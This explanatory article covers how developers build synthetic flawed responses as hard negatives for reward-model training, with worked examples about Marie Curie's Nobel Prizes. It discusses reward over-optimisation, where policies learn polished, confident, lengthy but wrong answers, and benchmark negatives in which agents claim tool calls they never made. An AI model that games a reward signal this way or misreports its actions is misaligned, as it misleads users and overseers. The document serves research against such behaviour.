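# Synthetic flawed responses as hard negatives for training reward models

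## What is a flawed response meant to teach a reward model?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of chat assistants train one on judgements about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train another model, the policy, which writes the answers users see, or to filter the policy's answers. They use a reward model because human raters are too slow and too expensive to read everything the policy writes during training. A well-known weakness of this arrangement, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is that the policy drifts towards whatever scores well, including answers with flaws that the reward model does not penalize.

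Synthetic flawed responses are one proposed way to correct weaknesses in a reward model. A developer either damages a good answer, for example by changing a date, inventing a citation or cutting off the ending, or asks a language model to write a worse answer from scratch. The developer then adds the flawed answer to the training data as the rejected response in a comparison, hoping the reward model will learn to give low scores to answers with that defect.

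### Learning from pairs

The unit of training is the preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen response y+ and a rejected response y−. The reward model r scores both, and the difference between the scores, r(x, y+) − r(x, y−), is the margin. The usual training recipe turns the margin into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y+ beats y−) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

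Training then minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), which shrinks as the margin between the two scores grows. The loss depends only on this margin, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

How much the model learns from a pair depends on the gradient of this loss, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters. The gradient has two parts: a direction that raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one, and a weight, 1 − σ(margin), that scales the step.

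| Margin | Probability given to the correct ranking | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

A pair at margin −1, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order, has about forty times the weight of a pair at margin 4, which barely changes the parameters. In a batch of 1,000 pairs with 990 at margin 4 and ten at margin −1, those ten supply 29% of the total weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining". For the same reason, once the reward model has learned to separate gibberish from a decent answer, training on more gibberish adds almost nothing.

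A hard negative is a rejected response that the current reward model scores close to the chosen one, or above it. Because the model changes during training, a pair that is hard at the start may be easy a few thousand steps later.

Besides the weight, the size of an update depends on how differently the model represents the two responses, as *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear layer on top that turns an internal representation of the response into a score. For the linear layer, the length of the gradient is exactly the weight multiplied by the distance between the two representations. For the layers beneath, the paper derives an upper bound of the same form. Two nearly identical answers have nearly identical representations, so their gradients mostly cancel. As an example with invented distances, a misranked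 pair might have margin −1 and representations 0.1 apart, while a correctly ranked pair has margin 2 and representations 1 apart. The linear layer's gradient has length 0.07 for the first pair and 0.12 for the second, so the correctly ranked pair gets the larger update even though it needs no correction.

This is a particular problem for flawed responses, because the cleanest way to make one is to change a single fact and leave the rest alone, which also produces the closest pairs. Xie and colleagues compensate by giving close pairs more weight and distant pairs less. They report gains of over 5% on the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. The gains are in ranking accuracy on fixed pairs, and the reward models had only two or three billion parameters.

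### What ordinary pairs leave out

Developers usually collect preference pairs by sampling two answers to one prompt and having a person or a model pick the better one. This does not ensure that the answers differ in how well they serve the prompt. In the causal account given by *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a preference label depends on how well each response serves the prompt, but it may also depend on artefacts such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, which a reader could spot without looking at the prompt. If quality and an artefact always go together, training cannot separate them, because a reward model that scores the artefact fits the labels as well as one that scores quality. In the paper's hypothetical dataset, the longer response wins 80% of the time, so a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

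Real imbalances look milder, at least for the features that researchers have counted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which underlies many of the best open reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Such imbalances can still do harm. The paper also compared people's preferences with a reward model's on pairs built to differ mainly in one feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness). On average, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the human preferences and at +0.36 with the reward model's.

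Pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's probably adds to the problem. The strong model should win most of the comparisons, and its answers will also tend to have more fluent prose, tidier headings and a more assured tone. The rejected answers then have a weak model's faults, such as being clumsy, thin or beside the point. They will rarely include an answer that is well organised and confident but wrong, and some answers of that kind may even be labelled as chosen because the annotator missed the error.

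Suppose a prompt asks for the year of a treaty. The chosen answer has headings and the right year, while the rejected one rambles and gets the year wrong. A reward model can rank this pair correctly by tracking either the year or the headings, and the loss is the same either way. If the rejected response is instead a copy of the well-organised answer with the wrong year, the headings no longer help. This pair is meant to teach the model to respond to the year, since that is the only way left to lower the loss.

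### Over-optimisation

Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point, so training maximises the average score minus a constant times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters.

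Both methods favour the highest-scoring responses the policy can produce, whereas a fixed test set measures how a reward model ranks the answers in that set. An exploit is a defect or surface feature that raises the score without making the response better. When N is large enough, even a rare exploit is likely to appear among the candidates. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

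Measuring overoptimisation requires a stand-in for true quality, since asking people at every step would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. Under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

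For best-of-N, the gold score followed R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and the constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with N up to 1,000, then checked it with N up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, d = α/β.

They also suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but the evidence for this turned out to be weak. That should worry anyone who judges flawed responses by test-set results. Most published work on flawed responses reports ranking accuracy on fixed pairs, without any optimisation.

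The problem persists in models newer than those of 2022. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. The proxy reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 0.43. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and became full of citations and legal phrasing. These are more or less the confident, polished wrong answers that ordinary preference data lack.

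An imperfect reward model does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-N does no damage. The harmful errors are those that favour features optimisation can easily produce, presumably including length and an assured tone.

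More ordinary training data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best gold score achieved at any number of candidates grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, that square root grows by a factor of only 1.4. Their scaling law covers only this peak score, not how far quality falls beyond the peak. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows over-optimisation, though according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) the gains shrink from round to round.

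The theory of Aouad and colleagues assumes that whoever selects the pairs for comparison has no information about the true quality of the responses. A developer who plants an error knows which response is worse, so the theoretical ceiling does not apply to such pairs, although this does not show that they do better.

### From face detectors to chat answers

Collecting a model's mistakes and training on them is a much older practice than reward modeling. An object detector that slides a window across photographs may have to classify 100,000 patches of background for every object, and most of those patches are trivially easy. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the standard remedy to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. Training starts with a small random set of background patches. The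 detector then runs on more images, its false alarms are added to the training set as new negatives, and training resumes. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues, 2018) defines hard negatives as negatives that the detector currently rates as positive or ambiguous. The definition for reward models closely follows this one.

Document search has the same problem. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argued in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that irrelevant documents with near-zero loss yield near-zero gradients, and that a small batch drawn at random from millions of documents will almost never contain an informative one. They drew negatives from the documents that the model being trained ranked highest for each query, and refreshed the list during training. On a standard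 passage-search test, a score based on the rank of the first relevant passage rose from 0.280 with random negatives to 0.330 with these negatives, after the same kind of warm-up.

In object detection, mined negatives need almost no extra labeling, since an image patch without a face is a negative whatever the detector outputs. Preference data are harder to label because somebody has to know that a polished answer is wrong. Inserting an error deliberately means the flaw is known in advance, but no policy produced the resulting negative on its own.

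Researchers used pairs like these to test model judges before using them as training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a test set of 419 pairs, 319 of them adversarial. For the largest adversarial group, they took an instruction and found a similar one. A weaker model answered the original instruction and a stronger source answered the similar one, so the answer to the wrong instruction was more polished. The researchers discarded candidate pairs that a majority of ChatGPT-based verdicts got right and checked the rest by hand. On a sample of the adversarial pairs, expert annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time.

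Two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating preference learning, ranked 31.1% and 38.0% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs correctly, compared with 68.0% and 70.0% of its ordinary pairs. Chance is 50%. The adversarial scores are low partly because the filter kept pairs that had fooled ChatGPT. But scores that far below chance suggest that the reward models favored polished responses, and that the worse response in these pairs was usually the more polished one.

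If a reward model fails on such pairs, the obvious next step is to train it on them. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) did this by adapting one of the LLMBar recipes. This and all later work of the kind rests on the claim that a reward model trained on rejected responses containing a defect will penalise the same defect when a policy produces it.

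## How are flawed responses written?

Developers write flawed responses by damaging a good answer or by generating a worse one from scratch. The methods differ in how precisely they control the defect, how much they cost and which defects they can produce. A single example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a user asks: "Which Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win, and how many years apart? Answer in at most three sentences." A sound answer would be:

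> Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. She shared the 1903 prize in physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel for research on radioactivity, and she won the 1911 prize in chemistry alone for the discovery of polonium and radium. They came 1911 − 1903 = 8 years apart.

Everything in it is true, and it keeps to the limit.

### Editing by rule

The method that takes the least compute uses no language model. A program finds a name, number, operator or sentence in a good answer and changes or deletes it.

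The choice of replacement affects how hard the flawed answer is to reject. If the program replaces Henri Becquerel with Ernest Rutherford, the answer is false but plausible, since Rutherford was a physicist of the same period who also studied radioactivity. If it draws a name at random and gets Henri Matisse, a reward model can probably reject the answer because a painter looks out of place, even if the model has not learned who shared the prize.

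Editing numbers takes more care because other parts of the answer may depend on them. Changing 1903 to 1905 only in the second sentence makes the answer contradict its own subtraction, and the reward model could learn to spot the contradiction instead of the wrong date. A consistent edit also changes the last sentence to 1911 − 1905 = 6. Changing the minus sign to a plus puts the prizes 3,814 years apart, an error too obvious to teach the reward model much.

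Other edits leave every fact true. Splitting the second sentence in two makes the answer four sentences long, which exceeds the user's limit. Deleting the last sentence leaves half the question unanswered. Cutting the text off after "1911 −" imitates a response that reached its maximum length.

Editing responses by rule gives the developer the tightest control, because the rest of the text stays the same and the developer knows where the defect is. A program can also make a million such pairs at almost no cost. But it can only produce defects that it can locate mechanically, so it can't make an answer vague or subtly change the subject. The edited answer can also be labeled worse when it is better. For example, deleting an answer's last sentence improves the answer if that sentence only repeats the first. And one-word edits produce the kind of close pair whose gradients mostly cancel, as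 Xie and colleagues showed.

### Asking for a named error

A language model can write errors that a simple rule could not. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus an instruction and asked for a response that looks correct but contains one of five specified faults. Each prompt included one worked example, always for the instruction "Describe a type of bird". The example of a factual error describes the kookaburra well but says it is native to Korea. The model had to explain the fault before writing the response, so the developer also gets a record of what was intended to be wrong.

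Applied to the Curie question, the five faults might look like this:

| Fault requested | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The full answer, but with Ernest Rutherford sharing the physics prize |
| Incomplete response | "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes." |
| Irrelevant parts | The 1903 prize, followed by an account of Curie's mobile X-ray units in the First World War |
| Omitted parts | Both prizes and their fields, but no years |
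| Departure from the instruction | An explanation of what the Nobel Prizes are and who founded them |

The categories overlap more than their names suggest. Park and colleagues used the same example response, a general account of birds, for both omitted parts and departure from the instruction. In their prompt for irrelevant parts, they also asked for an incomplete answer. They chose the fault types at random and produced 5,442 pairs of this kind. GPT-4 wrote the rejected response in 4,398 of them and Claude in 1,044. Because of this overlap, it would be hard to attribute an improvement in the reward model to any one category.

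Park and colleagues originally planned to ask GPT-4 for wrong answers that each exploited a particular bias in model judges. They had identified six features that mislead these judges, among them length and "concreteness", meaning citations, figures and technical terms that make an answer seem credible. But they struggled to get answers of the right difficulty this way, and asking for a particular error worked better. They give no figures for this comparison, so it rests on their experience with the prompts.

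A likely reason is that asking for a biased answer combines two tasks, making a real mistake and making the answer attractive. Asking for one wrong fact involves only the mistake, because GPT-4's normal style already makes the answer attractive. But the developer then no longer chooses which attractive features the flawed answers have. The reward model that Park and colleagues trained got worse on three of the six biases. The largest drop was on the preference for familiar facts, which they take as a sign that their recipes may not cover every bias.

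The method controls the type of fault but little else. The chosen responses came from existing datasets, so the two responses in a pair usually had different authors and no common wording. Each flawed response requires one generation by a strong model and one call to check it. Park and colleagues filtered out about 60% of the responses they generated, including the off-topic answers described below, so each pair they kept took about two and a half attempts.

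Telling a model which error to make works well for omissions, digressions, misread instructions and wrong facts on familiar subjects. On an obscure subject, the model may not have learned the facts, so a statement meant to be false could be correct.

A developer can keep the flawed response closer to the correct one by giving the model a correct answer to damage. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to tool calls, the structured requests a language model sends to outside software. The paper lists eight general errors, such as a missing required parameter or a value of the wrong type, and adds a list of specific errors for each tool. A model then inserts these errors into correct calls. For example, if the correct call looks up a laureate by name and year, the flawed one might leave out the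 year.

Cui and colleagues tuned a policy directly on the resulting pairs, using direct preference optimisation. Because the pairs differed by only a few tokens, the gradient almost vanished, and the probability of the correct calls fell along with that of the flawed ones. They switched to a loss that weights good and bad examples separately. Their experiment doesn't involve a reward model, but the weak gradient resembles the problem that Xie and colleagues found in reward models.

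### Degrading one quality at a time

Some defects, such as vagueness and wordiness, are matters of degree, and an answer can have them without containing any specific error that a developer could name. To create such a defect, a model can rewrite a good answer to make it worse in one respect while changing as little else as possible.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced a training method called CROME in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. For each question, they first ask a language model which qualities matter in an answer, such as accuracy or conciseness. The model then rewrites the better answer of an existing preference pair to degrade one of these qualities at a time, and each rewrite serves as a rejected response. It also rewrites the worse answer to improve one quality at a time. These rewrites serve as chosen responses, with the original worse answer as the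 rejected one.

For the Curie question, the list of qualities might include specificity. A response made less specific could read: "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in the early twentieth century. She shared one with colleagues and later won another for her discoveries. They came several years apart." Every sentence is still true, and the answer still has three sentences, but it leaves out the fields and dates a user might want.

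A model that rewrites a response to change one quality can't hold everything else fixed. Srivastava and colleagues describe the ideal rewrite as a counterfactual, the answer that would have resulted if only that quality had been different, and they treat the model's rewrites as approximations to it. These approximations can be rough. In one of their examples, the original answer lists two causes of global warming, and the version with improved accuracy adds explanations of how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker surfaces absorb radiation. The new version is more informative, but a reward model could just as easily learn from this pair to prefer more explanation as to prefer accuracy.

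This method takes more model calls per question than prompting for a single error, but it also yields more pairs. In the CROME pipeline, five qualities give five degraded versions of the good answer and five improved versions of the bad one. If each rewrite takes one call, the total is eleven model calls for up to ten new pairs, before any checking. The developer chooses which quality each rewrite is meant to change, and can target vagueness, wordiness or poor organisation, which no rule can produce. Using this method to insert a wrong date is wasteful, since a rule can do that without changing the rest of the text.

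### Answering a different question

A flawed response needn't contain any error at all. It can be an excellent answer to something the user didn't ask.

Park and colleagues produced 3,062 pairs this way, following the LLMBar recipe. GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, a separate call checked that it asked for something different, and GPT-4 then answered it. The chosen response came from the weaker GPT-3.5 or from the source dataset.

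For the Curie question, the new instruction might be "How did Marie Curie discover polonium and radium?" GPT-4 could write a fluent account of how she and Pierre Curie studied the mineral pitchblende and announced both elements in 1898. The weaker model would answer the original question correctly but more plainly. Someone who saw the two answers without the question might well prefer the one about pitchblende. To rank the pair correctly, a reward model has to compare each answer with the original question.

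The method reverses the usual arrangement, in which the stronger model's answers tend to be the chosen ones. It works well for producing answers that are off-topic or that respond to a familiar version of an unusual request, but not for producing factual errors. It also fails if the new question is too close to the original. For example, a good answer to "What did Marie Curie win her Nobel Prizes for?" might give both prizes and both dates, and so also answer most of the original question. The method takes three or four model calls, depending on whether a reference answer is available.

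*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov et al., 2024) simplified the procedure by using a single open model, Mixtral. Mixtral first wrote an ordinary answer to each question. Given the question and that answer, it then wrote a modified question and a high-quality answer to it, which served as the rejected response to the original question. Because the same model writes both responses, the rejected one has no systematic advantage in polish. The pair therefore trains the reward model to prefer relevant answers without also training it to penalise a stronger model's style, but it does less to correct a reward model that already favours polish.

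Their experiments include a rare comparison of two of these recipes. Training on answers to modified questions gave 83.8% ranking accuracy on RewardBench's fixed pairs, against 80.7% for training on deliberately bad answers to the original questions. The gap is modest and may be due to the particular prompt used for the bad answers, but it suggests that a model produces more useful negatives when asked to answer well than when asked to answer badly. That would make sense, since a policy in training is also optimized to score well.

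Wang and colleagues trained a judge that writes out its reasoning and then picks one of two answers, so it isn't a reward model in the sense of giving a numerical score. They started from Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and used 20,582 reasoning prompts from real users. Five rounds of training raised the judge's RewardBench score from 75.4% to 88.3%, and its score on the hard chat category from 58.9% to 84.2%. Most of that category comes from LLMBar, and some LLMBar pairs were made in much the same way as the training pairs, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the method. But the safety score also rose, from 69.2% to 91.5%, and familiarity with off-topic answers is a less obvious explanation for that gain.

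### Contrasting prompts

The simplest way to get a worse answer from a model is to ask for one with almost the same prompt used to get a good one. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) inserts a short description of the reply just before the model starts writing it. For example, one prompt describes the reply as harmless and the other as harmful. The model answers both prompts, and the answer to the first becomes the chosen response without any judge comparing the two.

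The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the target quality but otherwise be as similar as possible. Yang and colleagues found that keeping the prompts otherwise similar often deserves more attention, because even small changes in wording strongly affect the model's response. They wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one pair for helpfulness and three pairs for story outlines.

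For the Curie question, the descriptions might be "giving an accurate answer" and "giving an inaccurate answer". The developer decides which response should be worse, but not what is wrong with it. Under the second description, the model might date the chemistry prize to 1921, leave out physics, or claim that Curie won three prizes. It might also still answer correctly, and a weak model might get the dates wrong under both descriptions. The label is then wrong or meaningless, and the procedure does not detect this.

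Yang and colleagues accept easier pairs in exchange for more reliable labels, and they get both by using contrasting prompts to push the two answers further apart. Another common way to avoid human annotators is to sample two answers from the same prompt and have a model judge them. Those answers are often about equally good, so the judge's choice is close to arbitrary. In one of their examples, both replies help a user spread an accusation, and the judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. That was a fairly typical preference in their data, at the 60th percentile of confidence.

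These responses are, by design, not especially hard negatives. The method is most useful for broad qualities, such as harmlessness, that a model can raise or lower in a response but a developer would struggle to break down into specific errors. Each pair takes two generations and no judging, and the developer can use the same model they later want to improve.

RLCD is also one of the few projects here to train a policy against the resulting reward model. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and had people compare its answers with those of a policy trained on the judged pairs. When the 7-billion-parameter model had also written the training pairs, RLCD scored 5.88 for helpfulness and the other policy 3.12, on a scale where the two scores add up to nine. When a 30-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the pairs, the scores were 4.51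 and 4.49. The larger model was presumably a better judge, so the cleaner labels from contrasting prompts no longer gave much advantage. These comparisons measure the final policy's quality and don't show whether over-optimisation set in later or more slowly.

### Agent trajectories

The same methods extend to agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps with outside tools. The evaluator then scores a trajectory, the full record of user messages, tool calls, tool outputs and replies. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test set of 1,171 trajectory pairs. About 70% of its trajectories come from agents that simply attempted the tasks, 22% from edits by a language model and 8% from rules.

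The rules resemble those for chat answers but use the structure of the record. In planning tasks, the flawed response drops or swaps a constraint on budget, time or order, contains an arithmetic mistake, or replaces an entity with a similar one. After a tool returns an error, the agent repeats the failed call unchanged or gives up too early. When no tool is needed, the agent makes a pointless call or claims to have used a tool that it never called.

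For the subtler negatives, a language model edits one of the best trajectories available for a task. It has to introduce a single fault, keep the original style, and change only the text that the user sees, not the tool calls or their outputs. Wang and colleagues discard the result if it changes the user's request, contradicts a tool output by accident, or differs so much in length or format that the pair becomes trivial to tell apart.

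Suppose an agent answers the Curie question by querying a database of laureates. The database returns 1903 and 1911, and the agent reports both years. A minimal edit changes 1903 to 1905 in the agent's message and leaves the database output alone. An evaluator can find the error without knowing anything about Marie Curie, since the correct year appears a few lines earlier. The same edit in an ordinary chat answer tests a different ability, because the correct year would have to come from the reward model itself.

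Matching the lengths of chosen and rejected trajectories worked well in most of the benchmark. In the hard single-turn planning tasks, for example, chosen trajectories average 4,340 tokens and rejected ones 4,355. The matching failed for tasks where the agent should refuse a harmful request. In those tasks, rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens and chosen ones 1,219, perhaps because an agent that complies has more to write. A reward model that preferred shorter trajectories could do well on those 51 pairs.

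Judging the candidates takes most of the compute. If J judges score all N candidate trajectories for each of S tasks, that takes S × N × J calls. Checking P finished pairs per task with J′ further judges adds S × P × J′. With invented but reasonable numbers, 1,000 tasks with ten candidates each, three judges, and four pairs per task checked once would need 34,000 judge calls for at most 4,000 pairs. Each call must also include a whole trajectory, which can be thousands of tokens long. By comparison, two minimal edits per task would add only 2,000 writing calls.

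Wang and colleagues propose the pipeline for making training data, but they used the pairs to test existing evaluators. The best evaluator ranked 70% of the pairs correctly on average across the benchmark's categories, and the ordinary reward models ranged from 53% to 69%. These are again accuracies on fixed pairs, so they suggest that the negatives are hard but not that training on them would help.

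### Wrong answers in mathematics

In mathematics a developer can usually check the final answer, which makes wrong ones easy to collect. The model's own mistakes can supply them, but it may not make any on easy problems. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) therefore samples four wrong answers per problem from the model and, if the model keeps getting the problem right, makes wrong answers by swapping an operator or reversing a sign. The paper's prompt for generating wrong answers includes the correct one and instructs the model to pick out the results of mistaken steps. If the model finds none, it uses a number that is off by one, two or 10%.

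These wrong answers are not rejected responses in preference pairs. Lee and colleagues use them to score the individual steps of a solution, and then train a process reward model, which judges each step instead of the whole answer. For a question q, a step s, the correct answer A and wrong answers Ã, the score of the step is:

score(s) = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average over Ã of [log p(Ã | q, s) − log p(Ã | q)]

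The first bracket measures how much the step raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer, and the second measures the same for the wrong answers. A useful step should make the correct answer more likely and the wrong answers less likely.

The last part of the Curie question shows why the wrong answers have to be plausible. The correct gap is 8 years. Suppose a solution contains the step "The gap is less than ten years", which raises the log-probability of 8 by 1. If the wrong answers are 7 and 9, the step probably raises their log-probabilities by about 1 as well, so the step's score is close to 0. If the only wrong answer is the absurd 3,814, which comes from flipping the operator, the step might lower that answer's log-probability by 1 and earn a score of 2, even though it does almost nothing to find the correct gap.

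Lee and colleagues tested the value of the wrong answers by leaving them out of the formula. They measured how often the process reward model scored a correct step above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.419 with only the correct answer and 0.765 with both correct and wrong answers. They also used the model to pick the best of eight solutions to each of 500 competition problems. It picked a correct solution 41.6% of the time with only the correct answer in the formula, 40.8% with only the wrong answers, and 50.4% with both, so the gain depended on having both.

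The number of wrong answers made little difference. One per problem gave the best result on the competition problems, and two or four came within a few points of it. Lee and colleagues suggest that averaging over more wrong answers dilutes the hardest one with easier ones. They didn't vary the source of the wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a flipped sign is as useful as a mistake the model made itself. Their theoretical justification supports using the model's own mistakes, because it assumes that the wrong answers come from the model's own distribution of answers.

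## How is a flawed response checked for being worse, and for being hard?

A flawed response is useful as a rejected example only if it is worse than the chosen response and the reward model doesn't already score it far lower. Asking a model to include an error guarantees neither, because the model may fail to make the error or may make one that the reward model already penalizes heavily.

### When the flawed answer isn't worse

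When a developer asks a language model to put a mistake into the answer about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, the result may not be much worse. The model might write that she shared the physics prize "with her husband and a colleague", which is vaguer than the original but still true. It might misspell Becquerel's name, which hardly matters to someone asking about the years. Or it might shorten the last sentence to "They came eight years apart", which many readers would prefer. Cutting padding also improves the answer. Deleting a "probably" can improve or worsen it, depending on whether the doubt was warranted.

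*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often the requested error fails to appear. Language models rewrote good answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to contain a factual mistake, a flaw in logic or a fabrication. Two large models then looked for the requested type of error. Depending on the type and the judge, they found it in about 39,000 to 47,000 rewritten answers, compared with 6,500 to 12,400 of the dataset's own answers. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so if each prompt got one rewrite of each type, the judges found the requested error in 61% to 74% of the rewrites. They probably missed some errors that were there.

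Small models seem to be worse at making errors on request. Rao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on flawed answers generated by models of three sizes. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, the policy gained 2.4 points when the flawed answers came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 17.8 points when they came from a model with 7 or 72 billion parameters.

### Checking the label

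The cheapest general check is to ask a language model whether the response is wrong. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 check every response with a requested error, and they discarded those that were accidentally correct. But GPT-4 had also written most of these responses. If it gets a fact wrong, it may write a true statement when asked for a false one, and it will probably make the same mistake when checking. A different model, or a lookup in a reference work, is more likely to catch the mistake.

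It also helps to tell the checker what to look for. In CROME, the method that degrades one quality at a time, Srivastava and colleagues give the checking model the question, both versions of the answer, the quality that should have changed, and a list of things that affect it. A degraded version passes only if that quality is noticeably worse and everything else is the same. In their worked example about global warming, nine of ten rewrites pass. The one that fails was meant to make the weaker answer more concise but also removed the header row of a table.

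One of the nine passes looks doubtful. It is a wordier version of the good answer, which states that cleared land reflects less sunlight. The rewrite keeps that claim but adds that the sunlight "is reflected back" once the trees are gone, so it contradicts itself as well as being wordy. It is still worse than the original, so the preference label is correct. But a reward model could learn to rank this pair from the contradiction and learn nothing about wordiness.

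A developer can check labels in programming by running tests, and in mathematics by comparing final answers. A damaged program should fail at least one test that the original passes. If the edit changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" and no test covers the boundary case, both programs pass and the label remains unconfirmed. Comparing final answers doesn't catch a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning.

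Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, try to close that gap with a program that compares each solution with a reference solution. It scores six kinds of fault: content that drifts from the reference, missing or extra steps, steps in the wrong order, contradictions, errors in algebra or arithmetic, and a wrong final answer. A weighted sum of the six gives a "wrongness" score. Checking one solution takes about 0.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 600,000 solutions would take about 100 hours on one machine.

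Human checking is the most expensive kind, and developers mostly reserve it for test sets. Park and colleagues wrote and edited 80 test cases until they all agreed that one response was objectively better and that the worse one had the intended misleading feature. For their 8,504 training pairs, they relied on models. Developers can still afford to check a random sample by hand. If they read 200 pairs and find 20 wrong labels, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 15%.

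### What wrong labels cost

Take a set of pairs that the reward model can't tell apart, so that it gives all of them the same margin m between the sound answer and the flawed one. In a share ε of these pairs, the label is the wrong way round. The average loss is then

L(m) = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − (1 − ε), so the loss is smallest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives

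m = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

With perfect labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With 10% wrong labels, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20, and with 30%, at 0.85. At 50% the best margin is zero, and above 50% the reward model learns to score the flawed response higher. The loss is lowest where the gradients from correctly and wrongly labelled pairs cancel. At a margin of 2.20, a correctly labelled pair has a gradient weight of 0.10 and a wrongly labelled pair has a weight of 0.90, so nine correct pairs cancel one wrong pair.

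Ranking accuracy on a clean test set can miss this damage, because any positive margin counts as a correct ranking. The size of the margin matters once a policy is optimized for high scores. Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points for a confident tone. If it subtracts 2.20 points for a false statement, a confident false answer still scores below a plain true one, but if it subtracts only 0.85, the false answer scores higher.

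The formula assumes that wrong labels are spread at random, but in practice they may not be. If most of them come from edits that shorten an answer, the reward model can distinguish those pairs from the rest. If 80% of the labels in that group are wrong, the best margin there is −1.39, and the reward model learns to prefer padding.

### Filtering for difficulty

Developers often run a baseline model over the new pairs and discard the easy ones, which would add little to the training.

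Park and colleagues used two baseline judges, GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had tuned on 268,000 examples of human preference data. They discarded every pair that both judges got right. This filter and the quality checks together removed 60% of the responses.

A pair survives this filter if either judge gets it wrong, so the weaker judge has a lot of influence. On the 80 test cases, each shown in both orders, GPT-3.5 picked the better response 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. More than half of similar pairs would survive even if the other judge made no mistakes. Both judges also differ from the reward model that Park and colleagues later trained, so the surviving pairs weren't necessarily hard for that model.

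Srivastava and colleagues measured difficulty with a baseline reward model trained on the original preference pairs. They kept a new pair if the baseline gave the labelled ranking a probability below 0.8, which corresponds to a margin below 1.39, or a gradient weight above 0.2. This test is closer to the definition of a hard negative, although they applied it only before the final training.

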